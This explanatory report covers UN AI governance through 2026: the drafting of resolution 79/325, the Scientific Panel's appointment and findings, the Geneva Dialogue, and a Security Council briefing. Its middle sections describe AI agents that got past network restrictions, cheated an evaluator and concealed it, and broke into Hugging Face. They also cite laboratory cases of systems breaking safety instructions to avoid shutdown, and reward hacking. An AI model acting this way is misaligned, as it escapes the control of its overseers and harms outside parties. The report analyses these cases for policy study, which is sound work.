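In February 2025 the two ambassadors circulated the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a summary of what governments had told them. It envisaged a panel that would conduct "horizon scanning" and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Neither phrase is in the resolution that the Assembly adopted in August. The ambassadors had warned that the paper was not necessarily draft language, so governments had not agreed to its wording, but it shows that the idea was under discussion.

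Under the first full draft of the resolution, the Panel would have assessed the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. ICC (2025), a commentary by the International Chamber of Commerce, quotes the draft clause by clause and gives the chamber's objections. The chamber wanted a clear statement that the Panel would not do new research, and suggested that the Panel "synthesize, distil and collate" information from other bodies. The final version has the Panel "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This is closer to what the chamber asked for, although governments may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons.

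The ambassadors' later drafts, of which the third revision is the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), show where the text became weaker and where it became stronger:

| Subject | Earlier version | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Panel assesses | Opportunities, risks, capabilities and impacts (first draft) | Opportunities, risks and impacts |
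| Structure | 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General, advised by 40 elected by the Assembly (first draft) | One panel of 40 |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them (second revision) | Candidates required to disclose them |
| Military AI | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI (third revision) | The Panel's and Dialogue's activities are also limited to non-military AI |
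| Next step for governments | A resolution on AI governance before a review of the Compact (third revision) | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

Dropping "capabilities" matters in principle, because whether people can control an AI system depends partly on what the system can do. It has mattered less in practice, because the Panel can still describe capabilities when it explains a risk, and the Assembly allowed it to publish thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. In September 2026 the Panel issued a brief on AI agents and loss of control, which served as an early warning, though it was not called one.

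The restriction to existing research is more serious because much of the best evidence about loss of control comes from tests inside AI companies. The Assembly gave the Panel no power to run its own tests or demand the companies' results. Maria Ressa, the journalist from the Philippines who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, later told companies that they held "far more that no one outside your walls can see".

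The change to the next step for governments may have been the most damaging. The United Nations' second revision had provided only for a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact. The third called for negotiations on a new resolution. The resolution would not have been binding, but governments would have had to negotiate each sentence, and any of them could have proposed wording on loss of control and seen who objected. The call for negotiations was replaced by the phrase "common understandings", which could mean almost anything.

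The ambassadors sent out a fourth revision on 17 July 2025. Their covering letter, by Chan Valverde (2025) and her Spanish colleague, gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object, under what diplomats call a silence procedure. The exclusion of military AI had previously applied only to the resolution itself. This revision, the last draft the United Nations published, extended it to everything the Panel and Dialogue might do.

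None of the versions of the resolution described here named loss of control, so no government had to remove it. This is some evidence against the idea that a few powerful states kept the subject out. It is just as likely that nobody thought it worth proposing in a negotiation about how to set up two committees.

### What resolution 79/325 created

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's president, rather than a country or group, had submitted it. Members welcomed it for different reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union valued the Panel's scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected strong support for capacity-building.

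At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It was therefore willing to oppose a text alone that morning, but it did not oppose the AI resolution.

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), lays down how to choose the Panel:

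1. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, with published criteria.
2. Candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their independence. They must go on doing so if appointed.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' own nominations. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
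4. The Assembly appoints them for three years.

The members then elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The Panel produces one report a year, presents it at the Dialogue, and can brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The limit on nationality is tight because so much AI work takes place in the United States and China. It keeps those countries from dominating the Panel, but it also leaves out many of the people who know the most capable systems best.

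The Panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a rule similar to the one the UN's climate panel follows. The Panel can therefore report that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow instructions, but it cannot recommend that companies stop building such systems until somebody knows how.

This restraint lets governments that disagree about regulation accept the same account of the evidence. A panel that recommended a pause would have immediately lost the support of some of them. But a minister who reads that a danger is serious and unsolved still has to decide what to do about it, often without any AI specialists on staff. Panel members can still give their own views. When Bengio presented the first report, he told governments that policy was their job, then added that "in my opinion" the present path was "seriously dangerous".

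The resolution gives the Panel no budget of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, including from companies, as long as the donors make them public.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly gave it seven subjects, including open-source software and human rights. One is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and another includes "robust human oversight". Participants can discuss loss of control under either of these two subjects, but they don't have to.

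According to the United Nations' page for the Dialogue, the organisers grouped these subjects into four themes for 2026, with human oversight under human rights and the safety of AI systems alongside the compatibility of national rules. A delegate who wanted to ask how people could stop an AI system that resisted them would have had to choose between the sessions on these two themes, neither of which was designed for that question.

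### The vote of February 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 experts for the scientific panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly's approval is normally a formality, but when the list came before it on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote.

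The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

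The Panel is not allowed to make recommendations, let alone regulate anybody, so the objection describes it poorly. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the Panel's work could lead. An authoritative report that a technology is dangerous gives other governments a reason to restrict it, and the planned "common understandings" might be a first step towards rules. The United States could not have been disputing the Panel's findings about risk, because the Panel had not yet written anything.

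Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Negotiators had made disclosure of such interests compulsory, but disclosing an interest does not disqualify a candidate. The Assembly voted on all 40 candidates as a single list, so a state could not reject one without withholding its support from the rest. The UN's account of the meeting includes no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

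Other states supported the Panel but had different hopes for it. China wanted it to make capacity-building a "core issue". Britain asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements. This was a sensible request because the Panel would have to write about loss of control, on which experts differ widely.

The vote was 117 to 2, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. Some delegations may have been elsewhere, and some may have preferred not to choose between the United States and the majority. The vote shows that the United States could not persuade many countries to oppose the Panel openly, but not how many countries worry about losing control of AI.

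### Votes on weapons

The Assembly handles military AI in its disarmament committee, where recorded votes are common and supporters of a text often accept that some states will oppose it.

| Resolution | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 79/239, December 2024 | AI in the military domain | 159 | 2 | 5 |

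Russia voted against all three. In late 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, and dozens of states abstained.

Unlike the civilian texts, these deal with control over the use of force. Their supporters want people to keep making certain decisions about force, and have been willing to press the point against military powers. More states also took part, with 184 voting or abstaining on autonomous weapons in December 2024, compared with 121 on the Scientific Panel. But the texts would not apply to a company whose AI system had escaped from a test.

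### The launch of the Dialogue and the Geneva session

The Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025 with an informal, ceremonial meeting in New York. It had not asked for a text from the meeting.

The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200 participants (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*) to over 4,200 (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*). A UN official told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered, which may explain the higher figure.

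Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, answered the American objection without naming the United States. She told anyone who doubted the UN's mandate to look in the Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems. That is a fair legal basis for discussing AI, but it would not settle how far the UN should go beyond discussion.

The Panel raised loss of control with the delegates that morning. Bengio said there were "still no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. Another member listed loss of control, bias, flattery of users and deception as ways in which systems fail to behave as intended, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", saying it contained only what all 40 members could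 accept.

Then 29 people spoke for governments and groups of governments. The United States did not speak. Most speakers had three minutes before the organisers switched off the microphone.

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, came closest to addressing loss of control. He said AI systems must not regulate themselves or "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". He also said voluntary principles were not enough, and wanted rules that governments could enforce nationally and across borders. He spent most of his speech on development, culture and children.

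Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, used stronger language, calling AI an "autonomous force" able to make decisions independently. He wanted the world to prevent existential risks and align AI with human values, which are terms researchers use about misalignment. But when he spoke of losing control, he meant control over language and culture, and the dangers he described at greatest length were people using AI in bad faith and a "new digital tyranny". He seems to have had several fears, perhaps including an AI system with its own goals.

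The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said that because AI agents can now take decisions, people might come to call a technology merciful or tyrannical, as they do a ruler. He proposed avoiding tyranny as constitutions do, by separating and decentralising powers and having independent judges. Spreading AI among many owners would make it harder for one person to dominate the others, but it would not help an owner who had lost control of their system.

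Lebanon's minister warned of "AI models gone wild" and said that no country could fight their effects alone, but did not explain what the models might do. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, mentioned that AI might develop into superintelligence. He called for binding rules wherever voluntary principles failed, but his example was military AI, the one subject the Assembly had told the Dialogue to leave out.

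In Geneva, Guatemala and France said less about the risks of frontier AI than their records at the Security Council might have suggested. Guatemala had suggested red lines on AI that improves or copies itself in September 2025, but its representative in Geneva spoke about indigenous languages, bias and the needs of developing countries. France's five priorities were children, languages, manipulated information, the environment and open-source models. They did not include the risks of frontier AI, on which France would convene the Council less than three months later. Different ministries sent these speakers, and the forum probably influenced what they said.

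Most of the others saw the danger as being left behind. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". Libya's Mohamed Menfi said Africa had fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. Saudi Arabia's minister, who feared that people would have to live without AI, asked the meeting to declare it an "existential necessity". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) likewise describes the meeting as a discussion of risks from the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

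That gap also affects control, because a country that depends on foreign AI has no say in how its makers test it and may have no way to shut it down. Several speakers wanted help that would both narrow the gap and improve control. Cambodia's minister asked for more technical skill among regulators, information sharing on new AI capabilities, and cooperation on monitoring incidents. Spain called for independent evaluation.

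China's minister, Li Lecheng, acknowledged "unforeseen" risks and wanted to balance development with safety, but gave more attention to equal access and open-source models. Zambia spoke for a group of countries that cooperate on AI capacity-building, which China supports. The group proposed that governments share safety-testing data and tools for assessing risk. According to the transcript, its statement began from the premise that AI "is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". In the 2024 resolutions, those words described what AI should be. If the transcript is accurate, the group stated this goal as a fact, though its proposal to share safety-testing data suggests that it had some doubts about AI's safety.

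### The co-chairs' summary and the next deadline

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, wrote a summary afterwards, as the Assembly had asked, but participants did not negotiate a declaration. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs found governments and other participants converging on four points: AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging effects; gaps in infrastructure and skills persist; human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

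Loss of control is not one of the four. That reasonably reflects the speeches on the first morning, when only a handful of speakers mentioned the danger. But looking for convergence favours topics that nearly everybody raises, and it gives a warning from a few well-informed people no more weight than any other minority opinion. The summary does not commit governments to anything, and no state had to vote on it.

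The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will have the harder job of leading consultations among governments on the "common understandings". These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens that September. That is the next scheduled opportunity for governments to put loss of control into an agreed civilian text. The Assembly may also decide at the review whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue, although it has appointed the Panel's current members until February 2029.

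## What has the Scientific Panel found about loss of control, and who disputes it?

The Scientific Panel has addressed loss of control in two documents. In its preliminary report of July 2026, it told governments that nobody had a reliable way to keep highly autonomous AI under control. In September it examined an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and found that the conditions for losing control had occurred together outside the laboratory. Critics mostly accept its account of what the agents did, but disagree about whether to blame the AI or the company running it.

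### The preliminary report

The Panel's 40 members published their first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed them. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covered seven domains:

- AI science and where the technology is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
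- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel covers alignment in its domain on security, systems and the environment (Section 3.4), which gives more space to cyberattacks. It wrote that alignment concerns arise when AI behaviour diverges from human goals and values, and it named four main risks: bias, deception initiated by the AI, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and loss of control. Misalignment defined this broadly includes both a biased recruitment tool, which an employer can stop using, and an agent that resists shutdown.

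The Panel wrote that alignment failures and security weaknesses make each other worse. The incident it studied that summer closely matched this description. It also said that getting agents to behave as intended, preventing them from deceiving evaluators and keeping them controllable as they improve "are unsolved problems".

Much of the Panel's reasoning about loss of control is in other parts of its report. The companies that build frontier models also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models may recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test might not carry over to normal use. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

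Adding a human reviewer does not automatically solve this. The Panel found that nobody had yet made human oversight a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person should intervene and whether they could reverse an agent's actions. The General Assembly had put "robust human oversight" on the Global Dialogue's agenda without defining it.

Meanwhile, agents were taking on longer jobs. One study the Panel cited found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. Developers reportedly used AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress. The Panel thought faster progress would also make loss of control more likely. On one set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers at jobs of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour jobs. The Panel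 warned that models had improved since those results came out.

This leads to what the Panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The argument is not enough on its own, because anyone who fears a technology can say that waiting for proof is dangerous. It is stronger for loss of control than for most of the report's other subjects, because a severe case might be impossible to reverse.

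The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and suggested more realistic tests, research into what happens inside AI models, and monitoring after release. These would all shorten the wait for evidence, but for some of the work outside researchers would need much deeper access to the companies' models.

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, according to the Panel's web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Gulf Daily News put it more starkly, reporting no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a fair summary, but few powerful technologies come with such a guarantee, and we can infer little from the lack of one about how likely the harm is.

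### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes what AI agents did between May and July 2026, while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. No human directed the individual steps. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose online platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to use.

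The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the attack "between May and July", but that was the whole period of the agents' misbehaviour. According to the OECD entry, OpenAI did not notice for days and the FBI became involved. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

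The damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or software, according to *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with two tests of hacking ability. The Panel had cited one of these tests, CyberGym, in July as evidence of rapid progress. The choice of target suggests that the agents were looking for something to help them succeed in their tests, not for money or a way to survive.

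The agents also did not copy themselves to other computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they kept running on OpenAI's infrastructure throughout, even while they were acting on the open internet. OpenAI could therefore still turn them off, so by the Panel's definition its failure to constrain them for several days was at most a partial and temporary loss of control. It was also a failure of detection, because OpenAI could only stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

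### The Panel's three conditions

Yoshua Bengio said that all three of his conditions for loss of control had been present in a real system. The incident supports this more strongly for some conditions than for others.

| Condition | Evidence that it was present | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal | The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and entered systems that nobody had told them to enter | They may have had the goal OpenAI gave them, success in the tests, without the limits it had in mind |
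| The capability to pursue it | They attacked a real company over several days with no human directing the steps | According to Recorded Future, the techniques were largely familiar from attacks by people |
| An environment that allows it | They got past restrictions, communicated between separate runs and went unnoticed for days | A more careful company might have closed these gaps |

The Panel traced the misaligned goal to training. Developers reward an AI system for results they can score, using the score as a proxy for what they want. In reward hacking, the system earns the score without doing the intended work, much as a pupil might copy the answers. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself, much as a pupil might alter the teacher's mark book.

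Training of this kind might well explain the incident. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. The Panel has better evidence of what happened than of why. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so the basic facts are fairly secure. But OpenAI had engaged METR for a brief review of specific questions, not a full search for root causes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

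Bengio said the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) had counted three major incidents of agents escaping their test environments by 9 September. The hack is therefore unlikely to have been a freak accident. But the agents were working on hacking tasks at the time. The incident is weaker evidence about how an agent that books flights or prepares accounts would behave, because such an agent has less reason to look for weaknesses in a network.

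### What the Panel inferred, and what it declined to predict

The press release for the brief, United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), draws two lessons. The immediate one is that OpenAI's tests lacked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The other, which the Panel considers graver, is that current training methods can give agents unintended aims, and that agents may then knowingly break safety rules and conceal it. More capable agents could make this worse because they are better at finding loopholes and hiding what they have done. The Panel left open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

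The press release goes further and concludes that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The incident cannot support that by itself, because it shows very little about how well safeguards work when they are in use. It mainly adds to the laboratory evidence by showing that agents are trying to get past safeguards. The more modest finding, that stopping these agents gives no assurance about more capable ones, is much harder to dispute. It requires only that later agents may be better at evading control, and the Panel had good evidence that agents' hacking skills were improving fast. The best score on the CyberGym benchmark had risen from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

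The Panel also inferred that failures could cross borders. It noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. Collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, and Bengio briefed the Council two days after the launch.

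The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. According to the brief, some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. The Panel also refused to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. By contrast, 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

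The Panel's caution is sensible, because one incident that did little damage is a poor basis for forecasting extinction. But that caution leaves ministers with no way to compare this risk with that of a pandemic or a financial crisis. The Panel could have reported the range of its members' estimates, clearly labelled as opinion.

### Safeguards from other industries

In the brief, the Panel reviewed methods from other dangerous fields as options for governments and companies, but did not recommend any policies. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, said that people in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The Panel's summary also lists nuclear power.

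Incident reporting is the most obvious remedy for what went wrong that summer. Outsiders learned about the attack because the victim spoke up. The agents had also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, and if they had stopped there, the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it. The Panel's preliminary report noted that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain independent databases. Because the usefulness of these databases depends on what companies report, a duty to report would matter more than another database.

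AI companies design their own safety tests, a problem that independent scrutiny would address. In July, the Panel contrasted AI with the pharmaceutical and aeronautical industries, where standardised assessment by outsiders is normal. Without such assessment, the public mostly has to trust the developer.

The brief says that neither alignment nor technical controls "are known to work perfectly", so a company should use several layers of safeguards, or "defence in depth", and not rely on any one of them. This works well in aviation, partly because mechanical faults don't try to evade inspection. A capable AI agent might, and if several barriers share a weakness, it could get through them all. Cybersecurity is a better comparison because its defenders expect an intelligent opponent, though that opponent is usually outside the system. Lu acknowledged that existing practices "may not be enough"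 and wanted new safeguards for both the AI and the system around it.

### Corporate negligence or misaligned AI?

The most direct criticism of the brief is Tucker, Dignum and Ericson's *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). They argue that the Panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do" because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route. They also object that the Panel, by starting with an incident involving agents, assumed that agents pose a new kind of risk, when the cause may have been familiar failures of secure design.

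Tucker and his co-authors give an account of the facts that is close to the Panel's. Both describe agents that pursued success in ways their makers did not want, after a company had failed to contain them. The Panel calls this misalignment and Tucker and his co-authors call it misbehaviour by OpenAI, but it can be both. Recorded Future likewise called the incident a failure of governance and control, though it considered the agents' ability to carry out a whole attack notable.

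The Panel and its critics mainly disagree about whether a careful company could prevent this, and whether care would still be enough as agents improve. The Panel largely concedes that OpenAI neglected basic precautions. If ordinary security would also contain more capable agents, the critics are right that governments mainly need to enforce it. If agents become able to plan ways around any barrier that companies know how to build, punishing negligence won't produce a safe system. Neither side has shown which is true. The Panel offers a reasonable argument about where present trends could lead, and the critics don't really answer it.

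Tucker and colleagues want the emphasis to be on legal liability, which has the advantage of giving governments a reason to act without having to accept a disputed theory of catastrophe. In this case it is clear which company ran the agents and whose systems they entered. But the damages for five datasets may be small, so a lawsuit over the actual harm might do little to change how a company as rich as OpenAI runs its tests. In a much more serious case, the harm could exceed anything the company could pay. The Panel had discussed liability in the brief, including the role of insurers and the difficulties of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering very large losses. It is therefore unfair to suggest that the Panel ignored liability, though the critics may be right that the brief gave it too little weight.

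### Do the agents have intentions?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already criticised the preliminary report's language in July, saying it made AI look like a "system from nowhere". He traced this to the Panel's definition of AI, which described systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentioned no human designer. The OECD's 2019 definition had described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". He also objected to the statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", because companies chose the training that strengthened it and then released the product.

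Salvaggio has a point about the definition, but elsewhere in the same report the Panel did acknowledge human choices, writing that AI persuasion "is engineered, not inevitable". A note accompanying the September brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. It adds that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The note answers his criticism well, whether or not the Panel had him in mind.

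But the Panel did not stick to it. Tucker and his co-authors quote a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, for the benefit of the group. "Willingly" is hard to read as shorthand for observable behaviour. The Panel issued the brief as an advance unedited version, so it may yet revise the wording. Others have used similar language. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB, a university in Brussels, criticised a well-known podcaster for describing the agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Techdirt thinks even "rogue" obscures the important issues.

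Restating the findings without mental language helps show how secure each one is. Two are easy to restate this way: OpenAI's agents broke restrictions and did things that made this harder to detect, and the methods used to train them can produce such behaviour. The claim that the agents did so "knowingly" is less secure, because it depends partly on what they wrote about their own reasoning. Tucker and his co-authors argue that such text reflects only what is plausible given the training data and the context. The Panel itself had warned in July that researchers need to make sure a model's written reasoning is faithful to what the model does. The story of agents sacrificing themselves for the group holds up least well when restated without mental language.

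The critics go too far in the other direction when they say it is well known that these models "categorically" lack intentions. That is a contested philosophical question. To avoid losing, a chess player has to plan for a program's next move whether or not the program wants anything, and a security engineer can likewise plan for what a model might do without settling whether it has intentions.

### The warning about fear

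The Panel launched the brief in New York on 21 September. The same day, Panel member Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), a report by the AFP news agency carried by New Vision, makes her remarks sound like a revolt against the Panel's message.

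*AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (陈, 2026), a fuller Chinese account of the AFP story, shows that Barral was responding to others, including the researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. An engineer who had left DeepMind in July had made similar remarks. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, said at the same event that people had long treated AI risk as either the end of everything or nothing at all, and that the truth was more complicated. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only reasonably infer, where experts still disagree.

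None of this contradicts the brief, which contains no forecast of extinction. According to the Chinese headline, UN experts had "refuted" AI doomsday theories, but the Panel members quoted in the article objected only to the confidence and tone of the predictions. The flat denial in the article came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who is not on the Panel. Barral also works for a company that would suffer if governments became frightened of AI. That is a reason to check her argument against the evidence, but not to reject it, and the Panel mostly keeps to her distinction between knowledge and fear.

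### How independent is the Panel?

Before the brief appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had questioned the Panel's working methods in a July commentary, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They asked how the Panel protects its independence from companies and governments. Dignum had served on the High-level Advisory Body that first recommended a scientific panel, so the criticism did not reflect opposition to having one.

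Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. (The fund's parent organisation has also given money to Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism.) The General Assembly requires members to disclose their interests, yet the report contained no individual declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues said these gaps were a reason for more openness, not evidence that anyone had captured the Panel.

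The objection is a good one, and it applies to both Barral and Bengio. Barral's employer sells AI, and Bengio runs a non-profit that develops safer AI and might benefit if governments worried more about losing control of AI. Full declarations of interests would help readers judge both, though they would not settle who is right.

They also wondered whether governments could filter the Panel's findings, as they do with UN climate reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. The preliminary report states that the Panel had full discretion over its content, and the press release for the September brief adds that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

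The same commentary complained that the July report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered everyday harms much more thinly. That is a poor description of the report, which has whole sections on human rights, children, languages and the economy but only a few short passages on loss of control. The complaint about evidence is fairer. The Panel criticised companies for assessing themselves, then relied heavily on benchmarks and other figures from those companies or groups close to them. This weakens the Panel's claims about how fast AI is improving more than its account of the Hugging Face attack, for which it also had the victim's version.

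Perhaps the most important criticism is that the preliminary report doesn't show how much the Panel's members disagree. They gave it their "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell whether 39 of the 40 agree that controlling advanced agents is an unsolved problem, or only 25. The commentary called on the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, set out competing views and state how confident it is in each. A good place to start would be the Panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

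## What happened when AI company heads briefed the Council in September 2026?

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that people could lose control of AI. France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), Security Council Report described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. All four briefers wanted governments to learn more about AI incidents, and sooner. Two months later, Britain was planning to pursue that goal outside the UN.

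### Why France called the meeting

Barrot explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to an exercise. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's infrastructure and tried to send malicious code under false identities. Barrot concluded that AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they are a real threat when they do. He also thought governments would be naive to believe they knew about every such accident.

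France used a different argument, that AI spreads dangerous expertise, to bring the subject within the Council's remit. In that argument an AI system helps someone who wants a weapon, but the accidents in Barrot's essay did not require anyone to intend harm. France may have preferred the argument about misuse because the Council already deals with weapons of mass destruction, but the essay gives a better reason for a meeting on loss of control.

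The accidents seem to have changed France's priorities. In early July 2026, its speaker at the Global Dialogue in Geneva listed five national priorities, and frontier AI was not among them. The attack on Hugging Face, which Barrot calls a Franco-American platform, began only days after that speech.

They do not fully explain the September date, since OpenAI had confirmed its part in the attack by 21 July. France held the presidency in September, when ministers were coming to New York anyway for the General Assembly. The news was also getting worse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on pacing AI development on 12 September. Two days later, a French diplomatic source said that the Council would probably meet on AI the following week, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026).

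France gave the meeting the theme "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". 尚 and 谭 describe its purpose as discussing how to respond to the risks that fast-developing AI poses to international peace and security. Britain and the United States had asked much broader questions in 2023 and 2024, including how AI could help poorer countries develop. A minister could still respond to the French theme by talking about weapons, but would find it harder to avoid the subject of risk altogether.

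### Who briefed the Council, and who did not

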